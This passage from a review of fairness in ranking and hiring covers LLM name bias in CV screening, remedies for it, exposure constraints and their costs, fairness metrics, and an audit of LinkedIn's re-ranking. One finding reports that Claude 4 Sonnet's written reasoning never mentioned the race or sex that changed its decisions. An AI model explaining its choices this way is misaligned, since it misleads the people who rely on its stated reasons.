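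The equal exposure in whole lists is weak evidence of fairness. Only about 12% of the pages in the top 20 were relevant, and an order that ignored the pages' content would also give both groups equal exposure on average. In the pairwise comparisons, the team asked about each pair twice, once in each order, but the shares of wins for women and men add up to only about 35% for Mistral and Llama 2. In the other two-thirds or so, the answer apparently changed when the order of the pages was reversed.

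### Names on CVs

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the retrieval stage. They added names typical of Black and white men and women to 554 real CVs and used three embedding models to compare the CVs with 571 job descriptions. For each description, they selected the most similar 10% of CVs, then checked whether the groups appeared equally often. White names had a significant advantage in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. Male names had an advantage in 52% and female names in 11%. White male names had an advantage over Black male names in every test.

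However, to reflect the US population, these tests used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 52% of the tests and white names in 22%. The models' rankings therefore depended at least partly on how common a name was, so the 85% does not measure a fixed preference for white people. This effect can still harm Black applicants, whose names are often rarer.

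Newer tests have mostly examined chat models that judge applicants directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large US firms. They showed 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the name, and each model answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. These are the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points:

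| Model | White names' advantage over Black names | Men's advantage over women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | 0.11 |

In the original experiment, employers favoured white names by 1.6 points. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and most significantly favoured Black ones. Similarly, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the original bias and has since brought some models close to neutral, but they did not test this explanation.

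Yes-or-no answers can miss differences that matter in a ranking. If a name lowered Man A's score from 0.82 to 0.795, the answer would probably still be yes, but he would fall from first to third among the six applicants and lose half his exposure. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared scores and found that names made no detectable difference with Minimax, DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. But Nemotron gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

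*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that adding a name that indicated sex or race to a CV with no name lowered the scores from some models and raised those from others. An operator therefore has to test its own model before deciding which group to protect. A rule like FA\*IR that sets a minimum for women would not help men if the model underrated them.

### CVs without names

Deleting names from CVs removes only the most obvious signal of ethnicity and sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each of 100 CVs, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to match those associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Gemini 3 Flash could identify the ethnic group almost perfectly from the languages alone, and hobbies and activities revealed the applicant's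 sex.

When the models scored each version from 1 to 100, the average group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs, although all the versions had the same qualifications. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was much smaller, averaging about 6 percentage points, but the models largely agreed on the order of the groups. Chinese men did best on average and Malay women did worst.

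Some of these hobbies could reasonably matter to an employer, since a robotics club suggests technical interest, but this does not seem to explain the whole pattern. In a separate test of four models, the versions of each CV differed only in the languages listed. No job required a particular language, yet the version that suggested a Chinese applicant won most often. The team deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gaps may be smaller with ordinary CVs.

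Embeddings also retain information about sex. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) trained classifiers to predict the sex of invented applicants from embeddings of their biographies and other CV data. Across nine embedding models, the classifiers were right 97% to over 99% of the time. When names, pronouns and titles were removed, they were still right 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also trained a scoring model to suppress information about sex. This helped mainly when the names and pronouns were still there, so they recommend it in addition to removing those words, not as a substitute.

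A real university application contains even more clues to the applicant's sex. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a model predicted sex from embeddings of applicants' CVs, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts. Given one randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman, it would correctly identify which was which 99.6% of the time.

### Instructions and edits

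The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests but failed when the tests included realistic details. With a description of Meta's company culture in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white applicants with the same CVs. For one version of Mistral, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The bias remained after the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

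Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably expose or reduce its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's written reasoning mentioned either. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models' internal calculations. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some combinations of these numbers differ consistently between texts about Black and white people. Suppose one such combination averages 3 for texts with white names and 1 for texts with Black names. The edit sets it to the midpoint, 2, for every text, so that it no longer distinguishes the groups. They did this at every layer, for both race and sex.

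The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The researchers found the combinations using invented cases and then tested the edit on real CVs, so these results are stronger evidence than those from a prompt that works in one setting. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot make it. The tests covered only interview decisions, and compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women.

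In a recommender, an operator can instead try to undo the effect of particular training examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*, do this with a method called FUDLR. It estimates which examples contribute most to a chosen bias, then calculates how the model's parameters would have differed without them and changes the parameters in one step. The researchers compared it with retraining that gives different weights to popular and less popular films, and with re-ranking afterwards. The test had 5,000 cases, each with one film the user actually watched next:

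| Method | Cases with the right film in the top five | Less popular films in the top five | Hours of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 110 | 32.6% | 34.8 |
| Retraining with new weights | 90 | 45.3% | 41.0 |
| Re-ranking afterwards | 51 | 40.8% | 1.1 |
| Retraining and re-ranking | 42 | 50.1% | 41.6 |
| FUDLR | 113 | 32.8% | 1.3 |

FUDLR is fast and keeps the recommendations accurate, but it hardly changed the share of less popular films. Re-ranking changed that share substantially but lost more than half of the correct recommendations. A weaker penalty on popular films might have kept more of them. With video games, re-ranking halved the number of correct recommendations and slightly reduced the share of less popular items instead of raising it.

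FUDLR had mixed results on bias between men and women. It reduced the difference in accuracy among the top 20 films from 0.93 to 0.58 percentage points when the prompt did not mention the user's sex, but the difference grew from 0.07 to 0.50 points when the prompt did.

### The order of candidates in the prompt

A language model's ranking often depends on the order in which candidates appear in the prompt, though it should not. If a retriever lists most women near the bottom, and the model ranks candidates near the top of the prompt higher, women will be at a disadvantage even if the model otherwise treats their CVs fairly. Shuffling the candidates first removes this systematic link between group and position, but chance still determines who benefits in a particular search.

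Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three models the same candidates (films or books) in 20 different orders to measure how much the results varied. With a small Llama model and lists of 25 films, two runs disagreed on average about the order of 18% of film pairs. Films that came late in the prompt were also more likely to reach the top five.

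The researchers then tested three remedies. One averages the rankings from three shuffled lists. Another, STELLA, measures in advance how the model's choices depend on position and uses this to correct them. The third, SGS, takes the model's first choice, removes it from the list, shuffles the rest and repeats. These are the results for the same model and films:

| Method | Pairs in a different order between two runs | Lists with a relevant film in the top five | Runs of the model per list |
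|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18% | 55.6% | 1 |
| Average of three shuffled lists | 13% | 54.8% | 3 |
| STELLA | 44% | 59.2% | Up to 10 |
| SGS | 9% | 56.3% | 25 |

STELLA evened out exposure, so that films from every position in the prompt had a similar chance of reaching the top five, but its rankings were by far the least consistent. Both can be true because a completely random ranking also gives every position the same chance. If 25 films were ranked at random, each would reach the top five in 20% of runs, but any two runs would order about half of all pairs differently.

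An operator who checks only average exposure could therefore approve a system whose individual rankings are close to arbitrary. The stochastic rankings of Singh and Joachims also vary, but according to probabilities the operator chooses. An unstable language model's rankings vary without that control, and two equally relevant applicants might not have the same chance of ranking high.

SGS gave both fairly even exposure and the most consistent rankings, but it needs 25 runs one after another, which may be too slow for live search. Averaging three runs takes less computation but helps less. *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes a film recommender that uses the same kind of averaging, adding up each film's positions over three shuffled lists. The paper evaluates the accuracy and explanations of the whole system but does not measure whether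 the averaging reduced bias. Bito and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

### Texts written by machines

Embedding retrievers can also favour people who use a language model to write. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reviews evidence that neural retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Researchers have attributed this partly to machine-written text being more predictable. Older search methods, which match the words in a query, do not consistently favour either kind of text.

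Training may be another cause. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares 13 retrievers on 14 collections of human-written passages and machine-written versions of them. It also reports training several retrievers on a standard set of relevance labels, and finds that this can teach a retriever to favour the machine-written versions. Labels that correctly identify which passages answer a query can therefore still bias a retriever towards a writing style.

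The bias score is the human-written passages' share of exposure in the top five results minus the machine-written passages' share. Suppose machine-written passages hold places 1, 3 and 5, and human-written ones hold places 2 and 4. With the usual weights, the machine-written passages have 64% of the exposure and the human-written ones 36%, so the score is −0.28.

If the same preference applies to CVs, an applicant who writes without help could rank below an equally qualified one who had a chatbot rewrite theirs. These tests used general search documents, so they do not show how large the effect would be in hiring.

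### One answer instead of a list

Many search services now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they retrieve documents, add them to a language model's prompt and show the user one written answer. The user no longer sees ten results in order, so a weight for each rank does not describe what a provider gains. A retrieved page may influence the answer without getting any visitors. A cited page may get visitors through the link, and a business named in the answer may gain customers even if nobody clicks.

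Gaps in retrieval and citation compound. Suppose a system retrieves large publishers' pages for 50% of the questions they could answer and cites 40% of the pages it retrieves, while the figures for small publishers are 40% and 30%. Large publishers are then cited for 20% of the questions and small ones for 12%. Small publishers are therefore cited 40% less often, although the gap is 20% at retrieval and 25% at citation.

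Auditing only the final answers would reveal this gap but not where it arose. Wu, Li and Wu (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, therefore examined both retrieval and generation, using scenario-based questions and comparing results across demographic groups. They found unfairness at both stages. Correcting the retriever's ranking may not be enough if the model then favours some of the documents it receives.

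The college-search audit found a similar pattern in Google's AI summaries, which suggests that unequal results in live services extend beyond the traditional list of links.

A single answer can also make exposure much more unequal than a sorted list does. If an employer asks whom to interview and the answer always names Man A, he gets all the exposure, and the other five candidates, who appeared in the sorted list, get none. Naming one man and one woman would give the two groups equal exposure, but if the answer always named the best of each, the other four candidates would never appear.

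The system could instead vary the name between answers. To make exposure proportional to relevance, it would name Man A 17.2% of the time and Woman C 16.1%. This can make exposure proportional even when no ranking of the six applicants could, as when the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. But about 2.4% of answers would then name one of the women, and the employers who got those answers would see only a clearly unsuitable applicant, with no better candidate further down the page.

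## What fairness constraints cost in relevance

An employer who asks for one name and gets a clearly unsuitable applicant is paying for the constraint that put her there. Singh and Joachims call this loss the cost of fairness and define it as

cost = DCG of the list sorted by relevance − DCG of the best ranking that satisfies the rule

Any other measure of usefulness could replace DCG. If the relevance scores are correct, a fairness constraint can't raise DCG, because sorting by relevance already gives the highest possible DCG.

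### The trade-off curve

An operator can stop anywhere between no constraint and full equality. These are the best rankings of the six applicants under tighter and tighter limits on the men's lead in average exposure. M again stands for a man and F for a woman:

| Ranking | Men's lead in average exposure | DCG | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M M M F F F | 0.319 | 2.647 | 0 |
| M M F M F F | 0.273 | 2.647 | 0.03% |
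| M F M F M F | 0.156 | 2.643 | 0.16% |
| M F F M F M | 0.090 | 2.640 | 0.27% |
| Coin toss between M F F M F M and F M M F M F | 0 | 2.636 | 0.42% |

Plotting DCG against the men's lead gives a trade-off curve, also known as a Pareto frontier. At each point on it, no ranking or lottery can reduce the lead further without lowering DCG. The curve gets steeper towards equality. Removing the first half of the lead lowers DCG by 0.16%, and removing the rest lowers it by another 0.27%. The swap that lowers DCG least is between Man C and Woman A, who differ by 0.01 in relevance. Full equality also requires putting Woman A above Man A half the time, and they differ by 0.03.

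### What makes a constraint expensive

The loss in DCG depends mainly on the gap in average relevance between the groups. Equal exposure moves 0.479 of exposure from the three men to the three women, so each extra 0.01 in that gap increases the loss by about 0.0048. If the women's relevances are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same coin toss lowers DCG by 21%, from 1.755 to 1.380.

These percentages make the first case look cheaper than it is, because most of a list's DCG would be there in any order. A comparison with a random order shows how much of the benefit of sorting the constraint gives up:

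| | Women nearly as relevant | Women at 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DCG, sorted | 2.647 | 1.755 |
| DCG, equal exposure | 2.636 | 1.380 |
| DCG, random order | 2.627 | 1.371 |
| Loss as a share of DCG | 0.4% | 21% |
| Loss as a share of what sorting gains over a random order | 56% | 98% |

When the women's relevance is very low, the fair lottery is hardly better than shuffling all six people, because it can't use the large difference between the groups and the differences within each group are tiny. In the original example, the fair lottery also loses more than half of sorting's gain over shuffling, but that gain is very small.

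The loss in relevance also depends on group sizes. If three men are equally relevant and three women are irrelevant, requiring equal average exposure reduces DCG by 22%. With 97 irrelevant women, the reduction is about 70%, because the men's average exposure must match the average for the whole list of 100. Singh and Joachims point out that the list's usefulness approaches zero as the irrelevant group grows.

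The fairness constraint reduces relevance more when position bias is steeper. If employers look only at first place, equal exposure gives that place to Woman A half the time. This reduces relevance by 1.8% in the original example and by 48% in the example with the very weak women. If employers looked equally at all six places, the constraint would not reduce relevance.

A fairness constraint based on relevance usually lowers a ranking's relevance less than one that ignores it. On Singh and Joachims's 25 news articles, equal exposure lowered DCG the most, followed by the constraint on clicks and then by exposure in proportion to relevance.

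### When a constraint makes the ranking better

All these calculations assume that the scores are right. If the scores understate one group's relevance, the sorted list isn't the most useful one, and a fairness constraint can improve it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) examined this possibility for the Rooney Rule in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*. The rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002, requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach. In their model, a committee picks two finalists, and applicants from both groups have the same distribution of true potential. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by a bias factor β. The rule changes the outcome only when both finalists would otherwise come from the majority, in which case the highest-rated minority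 applicant replaces the lower-rated finalist.

Potential follows a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest. The chance that someone's potential exceeds t is

t^−(1 + δ)

so a small δ means more extreme stars. Suppose that the bias is so strong that the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority one. Let z be the expected potential of the best majority applicant, and let there be α minority applicants for each majority one. Then, for large pools,

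second-best majority applicant = z × δ/(1 + δ)

best minority applicant = z × α^(1/(1 + δ))

The rule therefore raises the finalists' expected potential if α is greater than (δ/(1 + δ))^(1 + δ), which is a quarter when δ = 1. With 1,000 majority and 360 minority applicants, the rule replaces a finalist worth 0.5z with one worth 0.6z, raising the pair's total from 1.5z to 1.6z. With only 160 minority applicants, the replacement is worth 0.4z and the total falls to 1.4z.

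The rule is harder to justify on these grounds when bias is milder. If a mildly biased committee picks no minority finalist, the most likely reason is that the second majority finalist really was better. For δ = 1 and equally large groups, Kleinberg and Raghavan's general formula gives a threshold of about β = 1.85, so the rule helps only if the committee rates minority applicants at less than about 54% of their true potential. With 360 minority applicants per 1,000 majority ones, β would have to exceed about 4.8.

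These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that stars are rare and extreme. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if potential has an upper limit, the groups are equal in size and the pool is large, even a slight percentage markdown is enough for the rule to help. They also prove that in their power-law model, a rule that helps with a given number of finalists still helps with one more.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the model to whole rankings. Their rule requires every prefix to include at least the disadvantaged group's share of the pool. An unbiased ranking would match that share on average for any distribution of true value, as long as both groups have the same one. They prove that when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule recovers nearly all the true usefulness lost to bias. The operator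 can apply it without knowing how strong the bias is.

For example, 200 men and 200 women compete for 100 places, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a biased scorer divides every woman's value by four. No woman scores above 0.25, while about 150 men do, so the top 100 are all men. Reserving half the places for women has these effects:

| | Top 100 by score | With half the places for women |
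|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Average true value | 0.75 | 0.875 |

An operator who measures the cost with the biased scores sees a loss of 27%, although the selection has improved by 17%. But if the women's low scores were accurate, the 27% loss would be real. The scores are identical in both cases, so the operator needs outside evidence to determine which case applies and can't rely on a trade-off curve calculated from those scores.

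The model also assumes that the bias doesn't change the order within each group. If the scorer confuses strong women with weak ones, the reserved places won't go to the best women. The guarantee for rankings is weaker for short lists, where even an unbiased order often departs from the group's share by chance.

Celis and colleagues tested the rule on the scores of about 385,000 candidates, a quarter of them women, in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They simulated job searches, treating the exam scores as true values and adding bias against women. Women averaged 21 on the exam and men 31, but a minimum for women no higher than their share of the applicants still increased the true value of the top 100.

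They then simulated college admissions, assuming that the exam understated women's ability. They raised the women's scores until their average equalled the men's and treated the results as true ability. Setting a minimum share for women improved the intake when that share was between 11% and 19.4%, but not when it was a quarter, which was women's share of the candidates. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out, so fewer reached the very top even after the adjustment. The researchers assumed the bias in both experiments, so the results show what a constraint can do about such a bias but don't establish whether the exam has one.

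### Losses on real data

Published costs range from almost nothing to more than half. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, also used the Indian exam, taking the 1,000 best men and the 1,000 best women. Raising the minimum share of women in every prefix from about 10% to 30% lowered DCG by 0.4%, although only four women were among the original top 100. With admission scores for US law schools, the same change made no visible difference to DCG. This table sets the exam result beside three results from earlier sections:

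| Test | Constraint | What the researchers measured | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exam, 2,000 people | At least 30% women instead of 10% | DCG | 0.4% |
| FA\*IR, 1,000 defendants | Target share of 50% | nDCG | 1.4% |
| Seputis and colleagues, ten recommendations per user | Highest possible minimum exposure | Users' average utility | 15–25% |
| Li and colleagues, film recommendations | Re-ranking towards less popular films | Correct films in the top five | 54% |

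Much of this range comes from the measures used. DCG over 1,000 or 2,000 places includes a lot of value that any order would deliver, while a count of correct films in the top five excludes a film that slips to sixth. The small losses are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that fairness reduces relevance only slightly. Results would be easier to compare if losses were measured against a random order, as Rastogi and Joachims did in the simulations where their criterion kept 86% of the gain from sorting. Even then, relevance is only a proxy for what an operator cares about. LinkedIn, for instance, also tests the effect on its business.

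### Who bears the cost

An average loss can be small and still fall on a few people. García-Soriano and Bonchi illustrate this with eight people, whose relevance ranges from 0.97 for Man 1 to 0.62 for Woman 4. Sorting would rank them as follows:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Man 1 | Man 2 | Woman 1 | Man 3 | Man 4 | Woman 2 | Woman 3 | Woman 4 |

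In every prefix of three or more places, men and women must each hold at least half the places, rounded down. The permitted ranking closest to the original moves Woman 2 up to fourth place and Woman 3 up to sixth. Man 3 drops one place and Man 4 drops two, while Men 1 and 2 do not drop. Any single permitted ranking moves at least one person down two or more places.

García-Soriano and Bonchi's remedy follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Their "maxmin-fair" lottery uses only rankings that satisfy the group rule, and makes the average result of the person who does worst as good as possible. It then does the same for the next worst, and so on. In the example, it mixes four rankings, which give the men these places:

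| Probability | Man 1 | Man 2 | Man 3 | Man 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 1/16 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 3/16 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Average place | 1.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 |

Every man now loses exactly 0.75 places on average. (The paper prints the last two people of the second ranking in the opposite order, which would give Man 4 an average loss of 1.25. Swapping them gives the 0.75 that the paper reports.)

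To find such a lottery, the software starts with a mixture of permitted rankings and gives more weight to the people who do worst under it. It then finds the permitted ranking that is best under the new weights, adds it to the mixture and repeats. When the rule sets only maximums, or there are just two groups, the software can find that ranking by sorting people by weight and filling each place with the first remaining person whose group still has room.

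On the Indian exam data, the lottery roughly halved the worst loss at a small further cost in DCG:

| Minimum share of women | Places lost by the worst-off, best single ranking | Average places lost by the worst-off, lottery | Extra loss of DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 44 | 27 | 0.3% |
| About 20% | 180 | 96 | 0.7% |
| About 30% | 358 | 186 | 0.9% |

The lottery protects people only on average, so one draw can be worse than the single ranking. Man 3 falls from fourth to seventh place in a quarter of the draws. In 3/16 of the draws, Man 4 comes first with a relevance of 0.73, ahead of a man with 0.97. Like other lotteries, this one suits repeated searches better than a single appointment, although García-Soriano and Bonchi also recommend it for university admissions.

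Places lost are also a poor measure of lost exposure. Man 1 loses 0.75 places and 28% of his exposure, because the exposure weights fall fastest at the top of the ranking. Man 4 loses just as many places, but his average exposure rises by 19% because he is occasionally ranked first. García-Soriano and Bonchi leave open whether to use ranks or exposure. The method works equally well with either, so an operator who cares about attention should use exposure.

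### When measures of fairness disagree

A trade-off curve needs a measure of fairness as well as one of relevance, and the choice of fairness measure can determine which group appears disadvantaged. In the ranking M F F F M M, where all six people are equally relevant, the men get 12% more exposure than the women because one of them is first. But the woman ranks higher in six of the nine possible pairs of a man and a woman. An operator who measures exposure would therefore help the women, while one who compares pairs would help the men.

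Even two measures of the same thing can disagree. Suppose a site shows one item from each of two groups, both equally relevant, in random order. This treats them perfectly fairly. The item on top has an exposure of 1 and the other 0.631:

| | Group A's item first | Group B's item first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's exposure minus B's | 0.369 | −0.369 | 0 |
| A's exposure divided by B's | 1.585 | 0.631 | 1.11 |

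An auditor who averages the ratios would conclude that the site favours group A by 11%. Averaging the inverted ratios, B's exposure divided by A's, also gives 1.11, which would imply that the site favours group B by 11%. The auditor can avoid this mistake by averaging each group's exposure before dividing.

*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) checked 11 measures of group fairness against 13 desirable properties. The measures that compare shares in prefixes, such as rND and rKL, had only one of the properties, a fixed range of possible values. The exposure difference had most of the properties that matter when a page shows a small part of a large pool. The pairwise measure did best when the ranking includes everyone, but it gives a swap at the bottom of the list as much weight as one at the top. Schumacher and colleagues do not expect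 any measure to have all 13 properties, and suggest choosing a measure by the properties that matter in each case.

Their most worrying finding is that most of the measures they tested gave a score closer to perfect fairness when a minority was ranked last than when a majority was. If one woman is ranked below nine equally relevant men, her exposure is 0.18 below the men's average. If nine women are ranked below one equally relevant man, the women's average is 0.61 below his exposure. Both rankings treat the women as badly as possible, but the lone woman's score is much closer to the ideal of zero. A single pass mark for all searches would therefore miss the worst treatment of the smallest groups. Scores also change with the length of the list, so comparing a list of 20 with one of 200 can mislead.

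Changing the relevance scale can reverse a result. Schumacher and colleagues added a constant to the relevance scores for five queries. For two of them, all four relevance-based measures switched from favouring one group to favouring the other, although the rankings had not changed. They also describe an earlier comparison by Raj and Ekstrand in which measures did not consistently agree across data sets.

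### Shared tests and their limits

The Fair Ranking track at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, made results easier to compare by having research teams run their systems on common tasks with the same data and the same measure. Visser (2022), in *Investigating fair rankers under the expected exposure framework*, studied two systems from the track's first two years. In those years, the track used academic papers and grouped authors by their citation record and by the economic development of their countries. The 2020 track scored systems by how far their expected exposure was from the ideal.

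Visser found that making one system, which always returned the same order, more accurate was not useful, and that re-ranking its results for fairness helped most. This fits the earlier example with four search results, where even the best fixed order fell short of the ideal. The other system already varied its rankings to share exposure, and it benefited from better relevance estimates. Visser warns that the 2020 data set is too small for the findings to generalise far.

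The track's tasks and measures changed from year to year, so progress is hard to follow. In 2021 the items were Wikipedia articles that needed editing. According to Schumacher and colleagues, the 2022 track compared each group's share of attention with its share of the population using a divergence, which, like rKL, can't show which group received too little attention.

Recommender systems have similar problems. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) argues that researchers often propose and use fairness measures without analysing their limitations. It is often unclear which recommendations would get the best or worst score, and some measures divide by zero in certain cases. In the thesis, Rampisela corrects several measures and proposes judging a recommender by its distance from the trade-off curve between fairness and relevance.

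Measuring each system's distance from the trade-off curve reveals losses in relevance that people often miss when they compare systems only with each other. Suppose one system ranks the six applicants M F M F M F and another ranks them M F F F M M. The first system is on the curve, with a gap in average exposure of 0.156 and a DCG of 2.643. The second reduces the gap to 0.060 and has a DCG of 2.638, which puts it below the curve, because a lottery on the curve has the same gap and a DCG of 2.639. Part of the second system's loss in relevance therefore does not improve fairness.

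## Constraints in use at LinkedIn and in tests with recruiters

Researchers calculated most of these losses from stored data, but LinkedIn has measured a constraint's effect when real recruiters use the rankings. After a test in 2018, it began re-ranking the results of Talent Search, its tool for finding job candidates, so that men and women appear near the top in the same proportions as among all the candidates who match a search. Its engineers Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi describe the method in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*.

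### LinkedIn's rule

For each search, the system counts the men and women among the members who meet the recruiter's criteria. Each group's share of that pool, p, becomes its target. For every k, the group's count in the first k places must then satisfy

p × k, rounded down ≤ count in the first k places ≤ p × k, rounded up

If 30% of the matching candidates are women, the first ten places must include three women and the first 25 must include seven or eight. This rule is much stricter than FA\*IR, which allows for chance and would accept one woman in the first ten. The engineers thought their rule was easier to explain than one based on statistical tests. It also means that a recruiter who learns that 30% of a talent pool are women will find about the same share at the top of the results.

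The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top, much as FA\*IR does. If any groups are about to fall below their minimums, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group still below its maximum. For the six applicants, it produces the order M F M F M F. This lowers DCG by only 0.16%, but the women still get 25% less exposure than the men because the man comes first in each pair.

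With four or more groups, DetGreedy can fail to meet some group's minimum. Suppose two groups have targets of 40% each and two have 10% each. If the two highest-scoring candidates come from the small groups, they take the first two places. Both large groups then need a member in third place, but only one can have it. The engineers also designed an algorithm that always meets the minimums, because it waits until a group's minimum rises before placing anyone. LinkedIn still chose DetGreedy because it was the simplest to build, it kept the most relevance in simulations, and the engineers proved that it always meets the minimums with three groups or fewer.

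LinkedIn scores candidates in two stages, and only the top candidates from the first go on to the second. It re-ranks after each stage so that a group does not lose its places between the two.

### The test on recruiters

To measure the result, the engineers defined a group's skew as

skew = ln(group's share of the first k places / group's target share)

A group with exactly its target share has a skew of 0, and a group with half its target has a skew of −0.69. MinSkew is the skew of whichever group falls furthest short. For three weeks, a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters got the re-ranked results, while the others got the ordinary ones:

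| | Ordinary ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met every minimum | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Change in messages recruiters sent | – | Within 1%, not significant |
| Change in messages candidates answered positively | – | Within 1%, not significant |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the worst-off group had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. (In a worked example, the engineers give the skew of a group with half its target as −0.3, which is the base-10 value. If they used base 10 throughout, the shares would be 55% and 97%.)

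LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all users of its Recruiter product worldwide. The first two rows mainly show that the algorithm works as intended. The message results are more informative because they suggest that recruiters found the re-ranked candidates about as useful as before. But the engineers published only the totals, so the test does not show whether women received more messages, which is presumably the purpose of ranking them higher.

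### An outside audit

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) checked the rankings without LinkedIn's help or knowledge. The study used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, which costs $170 a month. Recruiter Lite shows at most 1,000 candidates per search and hides the details of anyone more than three steps away in the account owner's network.

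Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches in New York. Forty searches were plain job titles, such as "paralegal", and the team recorded the first 200 results for each. For the other 38, they used a language model to turn real job postings into detailed searches. They narrowed most of these until they could collect the complete list of candidates, which gave them the target share for each group. They repeated most searches on five days. They inferred sex from first names, and these labels matched their own judgement for 95% of 5,700 profiles.

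In nearly all the detailed searches, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. The gap had mostly closed by about the hundredth place. Across 72 searches of both kinds, MinSkew was well below LinkedIn's published figure:

| | First 25 | First 50 | First 75 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MinSkew | −0.360 | −0.278 | −0.247 | −0.213 |
| Worst-off group's share, as a percentage of its target | 70% | 76% | 78% | 81% |

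For the first 100 places, the audit's figure of −0.213 is much closer to LinkedIn's result without re-ranking (−0.259) than with it (−0.011). At −0.213, a group that should have 30 of those places would have about 24, whereas LinkedIn's rule would guarantee it 30.

Some of this shortfall would appear by chance. MinSkew is never above zero, so random variation in either direction lowers it. If a group with a target of 30% were in random order in a large pool, MinSkew in the first 100 places would average about −0.09. The auditors tested whether the average differed from −0.011, and their test would reject a random order too. The shortfall is still evidence that LinkedIn's rule was not in full effect on these lists, because the rule is meant to keep a ranking much closer to its targets than chance would.

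The auditors' comparison with random orders suggests that women's disadvantage was greatest near the top. In the job-title searches, women's average skew in the first 25 places was −0.253, compared with −0.105 in random order. In the first 100 places of the detailed searches, it was −0.090, most of which would also occur in random order (−0.072).

### Possible explanations

Behzad and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for the skew. They checked whether smaller groups had larger gaps and found no relationship between a group's size and its skew. Exact proportions are often impossible in a short prefix (if women should fill 30% of the first 25 places, that is 7.5 women), but subtracting this unavoidable part of the skew left the pattern unchanged. Their statistical model also allowed for variation between searches and between days.

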